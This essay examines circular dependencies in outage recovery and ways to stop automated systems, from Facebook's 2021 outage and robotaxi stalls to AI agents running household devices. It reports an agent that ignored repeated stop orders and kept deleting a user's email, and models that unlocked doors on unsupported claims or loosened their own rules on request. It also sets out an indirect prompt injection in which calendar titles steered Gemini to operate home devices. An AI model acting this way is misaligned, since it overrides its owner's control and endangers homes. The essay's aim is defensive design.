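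Isaac and Frenkel reported for The New York Times, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that some Facebook employees could not enter buildings and conference rooms during the outage because their digital badges had stopped working. Security engineers said they could not get to server areas, and an internal memo listed security systems among the tools that had failed. Schneier wrote in *Facebook Is Down* (2021) that he had heard no badges worked, because they had to contact a server that was now unreachable. However, SFist's *Facebook Employee ID Badges Weren't Even Working So They Couldn't Get In* (2021) mentioned posts by people who said they worked at Facebook and that their badges were fine.

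Facebook confirmed that physical security had delayed the repair, but its post does not mention badges. A spokesman later told Communications of the ACM that the company had nothing to add to the post. The reports may all be true if some doors checked a central server and others used a list stored nearby. Or the badges may have failed mainly at offices, while strict security procedures slowed entry to the data centres.

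The repair team had trouble getting in but did not need a saw or grinder, although some people believed it had cut its way in with a power tool. Bakker (2021) quoted a reporter's correction of that story in *Disaster Recovery Process*, a discussion among network engineers.

### A repair that needs the thing it repairs

Zittrain, whose work on tethered appliances anticipated several of these problems, wrote that Facebook had "basically locked its keys in the car". If the press reports about badges are right, the repair depended on these steps:

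network works → server approves the badge → door opens → engineer reaches the router → engineer repairs the network

Engineers call this a circular dependency, because the network must be working before anyone can begin to repair it. Any of three fallbacks would let the repair begin while the network is down.

| Fallback | What it replaces | What must be ready beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
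| Mechanical key | The electronic lock | A key that people can get without a badge | A thief can copy it, and the door keeps no record of who used it |
| Guard with a paper list | The server that approves badges | A recent list, and a door the guard can open by hand | The list may include someone who left last week |
| Separate network | The journey to the router | Separate cables, equipment and passwords | Intruders gain another way in |

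A physical key is the simplest of these, but it is easy to store in the wrong place. In the same discussion, an engineer named Jeff Shultz advised keeping physical keys for every electronically locked room, and not storing them behind the system they are meant to bypass. Shultz also wanted door systems to fall back on something on the local network when the internet fails. Deleskie (2021), in *Disaster Recovery Process*, preferred a fire axe, which costs much less than adding 15 minutes to an outage of that size. An axe can get an engineer through an office door, but it doesn't help with a router that requires a password from a server that is down.

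The guard's list works best if the guard can also recognise people or check their identity some other way, because an outage gives impostors a good opportunity to pose as repair workers.

A separate network would save the journey altogether, provided that it really is separate. The chance of losing both networks is:

chance of losing both = chance the main network fails × chance the backup is down when the main network fails

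Suppose the main network fails on one day in 1,000 and the backup on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both will be down on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. If the backup sends its traffic through the main network, it gives no protection, because it will be down whenever the main network is, about once every three years.

That is roughly what happened to Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, on 8 July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) found that the network Rogers used to manage its equipment relied on the core network that had failed. More than 12 million customers lost service, for up to 26 hours. Rogers staff had to travel to the affected routers, and they could not easily call each other because they used Rogers phones, so the company sent them competitors' SIM cards. Rogers took about 14 hours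 to find the cause, a filter that staff had deleted while tidying up configuration files. It had first rated the upgrade that included this change as high risk, but its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating to low after the earlier steps went well, so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory.

Rogers has since built a physically separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies.

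Passwords can create the same circular dependency. Engineers at Google advise that emergency credentials should not depend on the usual sign-in service. They also warn that credentials that expire quickly, though normally good for security, will lock everyone out if an outage outlasts them. Extending their life makes a stolen credential useful for longer. The engineers also recommend regular practice, because people under stress may be unable to use a tool they have rarely seen.

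### What Facebook changed, and a circle that came back

Facebook (now Meta) thought its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is a reasonable choice for a social network, which attackers probe every day. Facebook promised better testing and more drills, including ways to simulate losing its backbone network.

Meta now tracks dependencies between its systems, but another circular dependency still appeared. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty update to a scheduler, the software that starts and stops other programs across a data centre. The scheduler began stopping programs that should have kept running. One of them stored data that the scheduler needed, so the scheduler crashed and engineers could not use it to reverse the update.

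The engineers recovered with a tool that can start a program without the scheduler. The damage stayed within one data centre because Meta had released the update in stages, and the engineers could send users' traffic elsewhere while they worked. Teams now have to practise with the recovery tool regularly. Mapping dependencies was evidently useful but not sufficient, and the staged release would have limited the damage even without it.

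### Locks that received another model's firmware

In August 2017 LockState, an American maker of smart locks, sent its 6000i locks firmware intended for its 7000i model. The locks of more than 500 customers stopped working properly, including about 200 customers who used them for Airbnb rentals, according to CE Pro's *Failed Firmware Update Takes Down 500 LockState Smart Locks* (2017). The locks could no longer connect to LockState's servers, so the company could not send them a fix.

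CE Pro wrote that the locks could not be locked. Graham Cluley's *Hundreds of ‘smart’ locks bricked by flubbed remote update* quotes a different account, in which the entry codes stopped working but physical keys still opened the doors. IBTimes UK's *Airbnb guests locked out as 'fatal' software update cripples hundreds* also reported that keys worked. For residents carrying a key, this was only a nuisance, but a host renting out a flat in another city had to get a key to the guests. The host could have avoided this by leaving a spare in a mechanical key box by the door, though burglars could then have broken into the box.

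Owners could send the back half of the lock to LockState and wait five to seven days, or ask for a replacement first, which took 14 to 18 days. HotHardware's *LockState Smart Locks Bricked, Left Stupid And Locked In OTA Update Debacle* reported that the company paid for shipping within the continental United States and gave affected customers a year of free service. LockState does not appear to have announced any change to how it releases updates. If the locks had checked a manifest like the one Moran describes, they would probably have rejected the other model's firmware. Sending the update to ten locks first would also have revealed the mistake.

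### Beds that needed a server in Virginia

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault began at the Northern Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to programs that keep DNS records up to date. One program, running unusually slowly, replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the record for a widely used database empty. The automation could not repair this, so engineers restored the record by hand, a little over two and a half hours after the fault began. Knock-on failures lasted until the following afternoon, about 14 and a half hours after the start.

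Household devices that had problems included Amazon's Alexa speakers and Ring doorbells, as well as beds made by Eight Sleep. The beds heat, cool and tilt according to instructions from the company's servers. One owner wrote that their girlfriend's side of the bed had stuck at 110 °F (43 °C), according to SlashGear's *The Amazon Web Services Outage Even Broke People's Beds*. Other beds stayed tilted, according to WDEF's *Amazon Web Services Outage Causes Smart Beds To Overheat And Malfunction*.

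Unplugging the bed would presumably have stopped the heating, but it would not have flattened the base, which needs its motor to come down. People can often shut a device down by unplugging it, but that doesn't give them a way to get it working again.

On Tuesday 21 October, Eight Sleep began sending out an "outage mode" that connects the phone app to the bed over Bluetooth when the servers are unavailable. Owners can then turn the bed on or off, change the temperature and flatten the base, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025). Since the company added this within about a day through software alone, the beds must already have had the hardware for local control. Owners had lacked that control because of a design choice, which a customer could have checked before buying by turning off the Wi-Fi.

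AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix it. It also began limiting how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. During the outage, some healthy servers had failed these checks. A similar limit might have kept some of Facebook's DNS servers reachable in 2021, although the data centres behind them would still have been cut off.

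### Reaching a computer that runs an AI agent

Rented servers that were already running when the AWS outage began kept running. This was good for most customers but would have been a problem for anyone trying to stop a server. For about an hour and a half, many customers had trouble signing in to the web console where they manage their servers. AWS's control software also lost control of some of the physical machines, and nobody could start or stop the servers on them through AWS in the normal way until it regained control at 5:28 a.m., more than five and a half hours after the outage began. For nearly three hours, customers could not open a support case either.

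An AI agent on one of those servers could have kept working while its owner tried to shut it down. AWS does not say how many attempts to stop a server failed. An owner with a direct connection to the server could still have ended the agent's program from inside, and some agents would have stopped on their own because they needed a service that was down. Customers cannot enter an Amazon data centre to unplug a server. Anyone who rents a computer for an agent depends on the provider's staff to do that, and should find out in advance how to reach them when the support page is down.

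If the computer is in the owner's own building, someone has to be able to get to it or its power supply. Stopping a computer is easier than repairing one, because a person can switch off a circuit breaker without a password, whereas Facebook's engineers needed permission to change the routers' settings. The breaker must come after the data centre's batteries and generators, which keep computers running when the mains fails. A power switch that staff can operate only over the network brings back the circular dependency. If a scheduler automatically restarts the agent on another machine, someone must prevent that too.

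Shutdown is hardest to guarantee when the agent manages the network or the building. During routine maintenance, an agent could mistakenly issue a command like Facebook's and lock out the people who would stop it, without intending to resist them. The doors, phones and accounts they need should therefore not depend on anything the agent can change. A mechanical key to the room and a labelled breaker inside would be a cheap way to do this. The owner could test the arrangement by disconnecting the network on a quiet morning and timing how long someone takes to reach the breaker. An agent that sends one command a second would send 1,200 commands during a 20-minute search for the person with the key.

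## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in the road

A driverless taxi that stops in traffic can endanger people, whereas switching off a computer in a locked room rarely does. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many taxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Unlike the inverters and buses, these cars have an AI system driving them, and a fairly small number of people help it remotely.

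### How a car gets help from a person

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that the car may also send a request to Remote Assistance, the company's team of remote operators, to confirm that it is safe to cross. The car then waits until an operator replies, usually promptly.

The operators answer specific requests from the cars, and the car's software can use or reject the advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 operators were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo wrote in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that an exchange typically lasts seconds, after which the operator returns to a shared pool. Each request goes to an operator certified for that type, and the car resolves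 most requests itself before anyone answers.

The software does not always reject bad advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an operator, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

### Why the requests piled up

Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars kept working for several hours. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

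Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. One car could stop several times, so some press and official accounts were mistaken in reporting more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

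Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. That ended new trips, but cars already on the streets still had to park or return to a depot, presumably past more dark traffic signals. Some of Waymo's facilities had also lost power. The city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. He is right that the cars could generally handle a dark traffic signal. But the rule that made them wait for a reply was also part of their design, and it did not adequately account for a long queue.

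### Seventy operators and 3,000 cars

A simple formula gives the number of operators a fleet keeps busy:

operators needed = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request / 60

Waymo does not publish how often its cars request help, and all seven companies that Markey asked refused to say. If each of 3,000 cars sent one request an hour and each request occupied an operator for one minute, the fleet would need 3,000 / 60, or 50 operators, so 70 operators would leave 20 to spare.

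If the cars run into problems independently, the number of requests in progress will usually stay within about 7 of the average of 50, because the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. More than 70 requests at once would happen less than 1% of the time, and a manager looking at an ordinary month would think the team had more than enough staff.

Suppose the power fails in a city where 800 of the cars operate. Each of those 800 reaches a dark traffic light every five minutes and requests confirmation every time, while the other 2,200 cars continue as usual.

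| Situation | Operators for the 800 cars | Operators for the other 2,200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 13 | 37 | 50 |
| Dark signals, every crossing needs a reply | 160 | 37 | 197 |
| Dark signals, one crossing in ten needs a reply | 16 | 37 | 53 |

If all 800 cars stopped in the same minute, the 20 spare operators would need 40 minutes to answer them. By then the first cars answered would be waiting at their next dark signal.

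Waymo's real figures don't fit this example neatly. If the cars made all 7,000 crossings between noon and 6 p.m., they made about 1,200 an hour, and 20 operators could have kept up even if every crossing had needed a one-minute reply. So the requests must have arrived over a much shorter period, taken much longer than a minute each, or been of a type that few operators on duty could answer. Waymo has not published the records that would show which of these happened.

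Hiring enough people for the worst case in the table would mean about 127 extra operators with nothing to do on almost any other day. Reducing requests is much cheaper, and Waymo mostly did that. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. Staff also get an alert when such requests suddenly increase. Zoox, a competitor owned by Amazon, told Markey that it makes fewer robotaxis available when its operators are too busy, which reduces the number of cars in the formula.

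The same problem would affect any company that has people approve the risky actions of its AI agents. Five people might be able to review the requests of 500 agents on a normal day, but a change to a website that all the agents use could cause every agent to send a request within minutes. The agents would have to wait, as the cars did, or the reviewers might start approving requests without reading them. The number of reviewers should therefore depend on how many agents could need help at once because of a single event (a common-cause failure), as well as on how often each agent needs help.

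### The ambulance behind a stopped car

San Francisco's transport agency presented the city's findings in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The filing describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called Waymo's emergency services hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

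At about the same time, another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about it at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 5:53 p.m., a dispatcher was still on hold with the hotline.

City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The surge in requests from cars had helped block the roads, and Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority.

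But overload doesn't explain every blockage. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo out of the way, more than two and a half hours before the requests surged.

The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency admits that it can't always tell from its records whether the cars or the power cut caused the harm. The records probably also omit some incidents, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city had documented at least four.

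Fire crews normally start by directing the car with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's speaker and microphone. A remote employee may then be able to move the car. If not, the company can release it for a firefighter to drive. In the city's description, both of these steps come after crews reach the company, which was hard to do that evening.

Stopping is a sensible default for many machines, such as a factory press, but for a car it depends on where the car is. Waiting at a dark junction lowers the risk of a collision there, but it can delay an ambulance needed several streets away. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), hundreds of frozen cars could block roads after an earthquake or during a fire. The December power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and extra remote operators can't help a car that has no connection.

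Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks would do something similar if no operator replied. Waymo said that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the operators. But in December, many of the waiting cars presumably still had a connection and were queuing for an operator, so a rule about lost contact would not have applied to them. A time limit on waiting would have been more useful, provided it left the car enough room to get out of the junction safely.

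### The cars in Wuhan

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, and some began stalling at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A later Chinese account, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), put the number at 80 to 100. By either count, roughly a tenth of the local fleet stopped that evening, with some of the cars on major ring roads.

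Police suspected a system failure. According to the same Chinese account, the cars lost contact with Baidu's back end, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule that made them stop where they were. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not published the exact cause by September. If the communication theory is right, more remote operators would not have prevented the stoppage.

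Other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars, but police reported no injuries, and passengers could open the doors. One passenger waited ten minutes for staff who never came, then pressed the SOS button and reached an employee within seconds. The employee blamed a network fault and said the passenger could get out, and the door opened normally.

Another passenger, named Lu, was stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road with trucks passing on both sides. Lu could also have opened the door, but judged it too dangerous to get out. The car repeatedly cut off calls for help, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. A journey that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Lu told Wang that the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. Passengers who can open the door therefore can't always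 leave safely, and the car should ideally have reached the roadside before it stopped.

Neither Baidu nor the police have said how long it took to clear the roads. Since some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, it probably took at least that long.

Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April and resumed it in early August, but only in some outlying districts. By contrast, Waymo was operating again the day after its stoppage, except in areas still without power. China also suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). It had begun granting them again by late July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. The long pause gave Baidu time for repairs, but the company published so little that outsiders can't tell whether the cars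 would now behave differently if they lost their connection.

### More stoppages after the fixes

California's regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, also relied largely on Waymo's description of how it protects riders during major disruptions. The commission asked for this in May 2026, and Waymo described its response teams and how it communicates with riders. In August, the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the December power cut. The commission's staff replied that safety on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. San Francisco had asked for a stricter requirement that companies have emergency plans and test them in exercises with local agencies.

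Since 1 July 2026, a state law has required companies to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). On 4 July, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks, and some ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow truck (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

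According to published accounts, traffic and flooding caused these two stoppages rather than dark signals, so the December fixes would probably have done little to prevent them. Waymo's alert for dark-signal requests covers only one shared problem, while an alert based on how long cars have been standing still would cover many more, including ones nobody has thought of. It could also stop the back end from sending more cars into the district while those already there still have somewhere to park.

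## AI assistants that operate household devices, and how to stop one

An AI assistant that controls household devices can keep sending commands after its owner has told it to stop. The robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan had the opposite problem, because they stopped where nobody wanted them to.

### From a sentence to a door bolt

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to operate a device. The program that runs the model gives it the names and short descriptions of tools, such as one that unlocks a door and one that sets a temperature. If someone types "let the plumber in", the model writes a structured request that names the unlocking tool and a door. The program turns this request into a command for the home hub, which is the computer or online service that controls devices from different makers.

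The program sends the command with an access token, a long string of characters that identifies an account to the hub, much as a password would. If the token is valid, the hub passes the command to the lock, usually by radio. The lock reports its new position, and the program adds the report to the text the model reads before choosing its next step.

In Home Assistant, a popular free hub program, most commands consist of a type of device followed by an action. Windley's *Childproofing the Control Plane* gives "lock.unlock" and "climate.set_temperature" as examples. A model can easily write such a command, but choosing the right one can be harder. Windley imagines an owner telling an agent to make the house comfortable, and the agent unlocking a door to let in some air.

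Agents make mistakes with ordinary requests too. A test called HomeBench includes instructions that mix valid and invalid requests for several devices. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) reports that the best model in the original tests handled only 38% of these instructions correctly. Newer models may well do better.

The damage an agent's mistake can do depends partly on which connection to the hub the agent uses. Home Assistant has a narrow connection for language models, which covers only the devices the owner has exposed and excludes administrative tasks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used a wider one that also manages automations, the rules by which a hub operates devices on its own, because they wanted agents that could recover from failures such as a cloud outage or a bad update, and the narrow connection did not allow that. With the wider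 connection, an agent can also create an automation that keeps running after the agent is gone.

### A calendar invitation that turned on the boiler

A stranger can also influence an agent through the text it reads. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated this on Google's assistant, Gemini. Gemini's orchestrator model plans a task and passes the steps to specialised agents for the calendar, email, Google Home and other services. The researchers sent calendar invitations to their own accounts and hid instructions in the titles.

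Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent then read the titles and passed them to the orchestrator, which treated the hidden instructions as the user's own. This is called indirect prompt injection. When the user later sent Gemini an ordinary reply, the orchestrator used the Google Home agent to operate a device. In separate experiments, Gemini switched on a boiler, opened the windows and turned on the lights in an apartment.

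To guard against this, Google let only the orchestrator start other agents and kept each agent's working text private. But the orchestrator had to read each agent's answer to be useful, and the hidden instructions arrived in the answer.

The study covers 14 scenarios, three of which involve the home. In others, Gemini deleted calendar events, revealed the user's location, sent out information about the user's email, or started a video call that showed the user to the attacker. The researchers rated each scenario by combining its likelihood with its worst effect, using a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They then estimated how much a set of defences would lower the risk.

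| Scenario | Main harm considered | Risk at the time | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Burglary, or photographs of the user at home | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Wasted energy and a small physical effect | High | Low |
| Switching the lights | Wasted energy and a small physical effect | High | Low |
| Showing the user on video | Loss of privacy | Critical | Medium |
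| Deleting calendar events | Missed meetings | Medium | Very low |

The paper reports that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, although its own list gives ten of 14, or 71%. Nearly all the scenarios received the same likelihood rating, because an attacker needed only a laptop, the target's email address and less than a day's preparation. Their risk ratings therefore differ almost entirely because of the harm involved. The boiler scenario's "high" rating is generous, since the researchers thought a user could easily reverse the effect, but it is reasonable for a user who is away for two weeks.

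An attack also depended on the victim's settings and devices. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The researchers expected most people to have kept the default, and a former friend or a colleague might count as a known sender. The windows could open only because they were motorized and connected to Google Home. Few homes have such windows, but connected lights are common.

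### Google's fixes

On 22 February 2025, the researchers told Google about the attacks and gave it 90 days to respond. Google added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers, programs that look for hidden instructions in what the assistant reads. It said it had tested these defences extensively and introduced them for all users before the study appeared. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working in an apartment.

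The lower risks in the table are the researchers' estimates. They judged how much more expertise, equipment and time an attacker would need to get past a combination of defences they recommended, which only partly overlaps with what Google installed. They did not repeat the attacks against Google's new defences.

Nassi and colleagues also recommended a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, a notice after every action, and a button to reverse it. They sensibly left the countdown out of their estimate because it relies on the user to notice it, and someone in the shower would not. Reversal is more useful for some devices than others. For example, a user who remotely closes a window an hour after the assistant opened it still doesn't know whether anyone climbed in.

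### Rules in writing and rules in a program

The simplest defence is to tell the model when it may unlock a door. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. In the tests, one AI agent controlled a front door and a second agent asked it to unlock the door. Seven conditions determined whether the first agent should do so. For example, a phone, camera or button must have confirmed the resident's presence within the last 30 seconds, and the house could not be in vacation mode.

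The researchers prepared 60 situations in which the door should stay locked and 60 in which it should open. They tested four models whose weights anyone can download, and ran two of them with and without extra reasoning. The table gives the averages.

| What protected the door | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87% | 1% |
| One sentence telling the model to confirm that the resident is home | 91% | 4% |
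| All seven conditions in writing | 25% | 17% |
| A second AI model that checks each request | 18% | 9% |
| A fixed program that checks the seven conditions | 0% | 0% |

The 87% figure is less alarming than it looks because nobody had given those models a reason to refuse. The 25% figure is more worrying because, in 177 of the 183 wrongful unlockings under the full written rules, the model had already looked up the information that should have stopped it.

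Models often accepted details that were nearly right, such as a name with different capital letters or a sensor reading a second or two past the limit. Some of these errors would do no harm, since a resident who was at home 31 seconds ago is probably still there. But the models also accepted some permissions that covered the wrong action or every door, which an attacker could exploit.

An unsupported claim of permission could also make a model less careful. With no rule, Mistral Small 24B checked the state of the house and left the door locked in 58 of 60 cases. When the same requests included a claim that someone had given permission, it unlocked the door in 53 of 60.

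The fixed program worked better because it checked only who had sent the request, what permission that sender held and what the sensors reported. It never read the message, so a persuasive claim made no difference. The check took about a thousandth of a second, and each permission expired automatically.

The models that guarded the door badly were good at writing its rules in advance. They correctly translated written conditions into the program's format in 28 of 30 attempts, and in the other two after an error message. But they also agreed every time the researchers asked them to loosen a rule for convenience. The researchers therefore let the program accept automatic changes only if they made a rule stricter, and required the owner's approval for any change that loosened one.

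These results have limits. The requests went to a test inbox, with no real lock attached. The models had been compressed to run on local hardware, and the strongest commercial models might follow written rules more reliably. The fixed program enforces only the conditions its owner thought to include. It also relies on sensors, so a thief standing at the door with the resident's stolen phone could meet those conditions.

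Windley proposes a similar check for Home Assistant. Every command from the agent would first be checked against a written policy, which could allow changes to the heating in certain rooms on certain evenings and forbid unlocking doors altogether. Windley had designed this system but not yet connected its parts. The check would work only if the agent had no other route to the hub. An agent that can run programs on the same computer might find the hub's access token in a file and send the command directly.

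### A house that ignores its owner

Making an agent more cautious can also cause problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, filmed scenes in which a household agent might mistake something, such as speech from a television or text on a screen, for a command. They scored 17 clips, only three of which called for action. One of those three showed a real fall, which the agent should have reported, and another clip showed a yoga pose that looked like a fall.

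The researchers estimated that simple detectors triggered by a keyword or a body position would have acted in all 17 cases. Most of the AI setups avoided nearly every wrong action, but only one of the nine carried out any of the three genuine commands, and all nine missed the fall. A program that never did anything would have been right 82% of the time, matching the best AI setup.

Three clips are far too few to estimate how often a household agent would ignore its owner, but they are a good reason to report wrongful actions and missed commands separately, as both studies did. They also suggest that a fall alarm should be able to call for help without an agent's approval.

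### The agent that went on deleting email

The best-known failure to stop a personal agent involved OpenClaw, a free AI agent released in November 2025 that runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's files, programs and online accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in late February 2026 OpenClaw began deleting email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab.

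Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task grows too long, the program replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said that compaction had lost her original instruction.

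Her screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. It kept issuing commands to delete email. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it, "like I was defusing a bomb", and stopped it there.

It is unclear how much email she lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says she lost hundreds of messages, but an AI system wrote that summary. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete them. One command in the screenshots refers to moving messages to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some.

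Yue's messages probably failed because they went to the model and did not interrupt the running command. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, a message that arrives while the agent is working reaches the model by default at "the next model boundary", meaning the next time the model gets a turn, and the current command keeps running until then. One of the agent's commands carried a note to keep looping until everything old was gone, and a command like that can delete a great deal of email before the model reads anything new. After reading the message, the model still has to understand it and act on it.

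OpenClaw also has stop phrases, which the surrounding program recognises without using the model. Within days of the incident, the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) listed new ones, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". All three of Yue's orders are now on the list. A stop phrase works only if it is the whole message, so "stop deleting my email" would presumably go to the model as an ordinary message. Owners can avoid this by choosing a setting in which any new message ends the current task.

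The stop phrases don't cover everything the agent may have started. OpenClaw tells owners to ask the agent to end programs running in the background. This is another circular dependency, because an owner trying to stop an agent may have to rely on its cooperation.

Yue's original instruction was also only text in the agent's conversation, so compaction could remove it. Permission to read email but not delete it would have survived compaction, because the email service would have enforced the limit.

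### How factories stop a machine

Factory engineers have long had to stop machines that are behaving dangerously. A European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, EN 60204-1, defines three kinds of stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
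- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

A saw that coasts safely to a stop can use category 0, but a machine that needs its motors to brake is safer with category 1. Category 2 is meant for situations such as a change of operating mode, and wenglor's *Stop Category* notes that nobody may rely on it in an emergency.

Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), an international standard since replaced, a single human action must trigger an emergency stop. The stop must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand where it was triggered, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The 2015 edition has much the same core requirements, according to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, and adds that people at the button should be able to tell which machines it stops.

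The EU's Machinery Regulation has similar requirements. If machines work together, an emergency stop must also be able to halt connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. The stop can supplement other protections but cannot replace them.

A stop message that the agent must read meets almost none of these requirements. The table compares it with other ways to stop an agent that controls household devices.

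| Way to stop the agent | What has to work | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Sending it a message | The model has to read the message and comply | Everything, until it does |
| Using a stop phrase | The program around the model, and the chat connection | Background programs |
| Revoking its token | The hub, and the owner's own login | The agent's use of other accounts, and whatever the devices are already doing |
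| Cutting power to its computer | A plug or switch within reach | Whatever the devices are already doing |
| Switching off the device | A breaker, plug or lever | The agent's control of other devices |

In a factory, a category 0 stop cuts power to the parts that move. Unplugging the agent's computer stops the agent immediately, but it doesn't cut power to the moving parts in the boiler and the lock, which have their own power supply. If the boiler is heating when the agent stops, it will continue to heat.

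An agent stopped by cutting the power may start again when the power returns. Anthropic's agent Cowork can run tasks on a schedule, and Willison (2026) noted that if the computer is asleep when a task is due, Cowork runs it once the computer wakes. This is convenient for a weekly report, but it is the kind of automatic restart that a manual reset prevents in a factory. An owner who has unplugged a computer to stop a misbehaving agent should therefore disconnect the computer from the network before turning it on again, and then delete the agent's scheduled tasks.

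Yue could run to a computer to stop her agent, but Gemini runs on Google's servers, so users can stop it only by withdrawing its access to the devices or switching them off.

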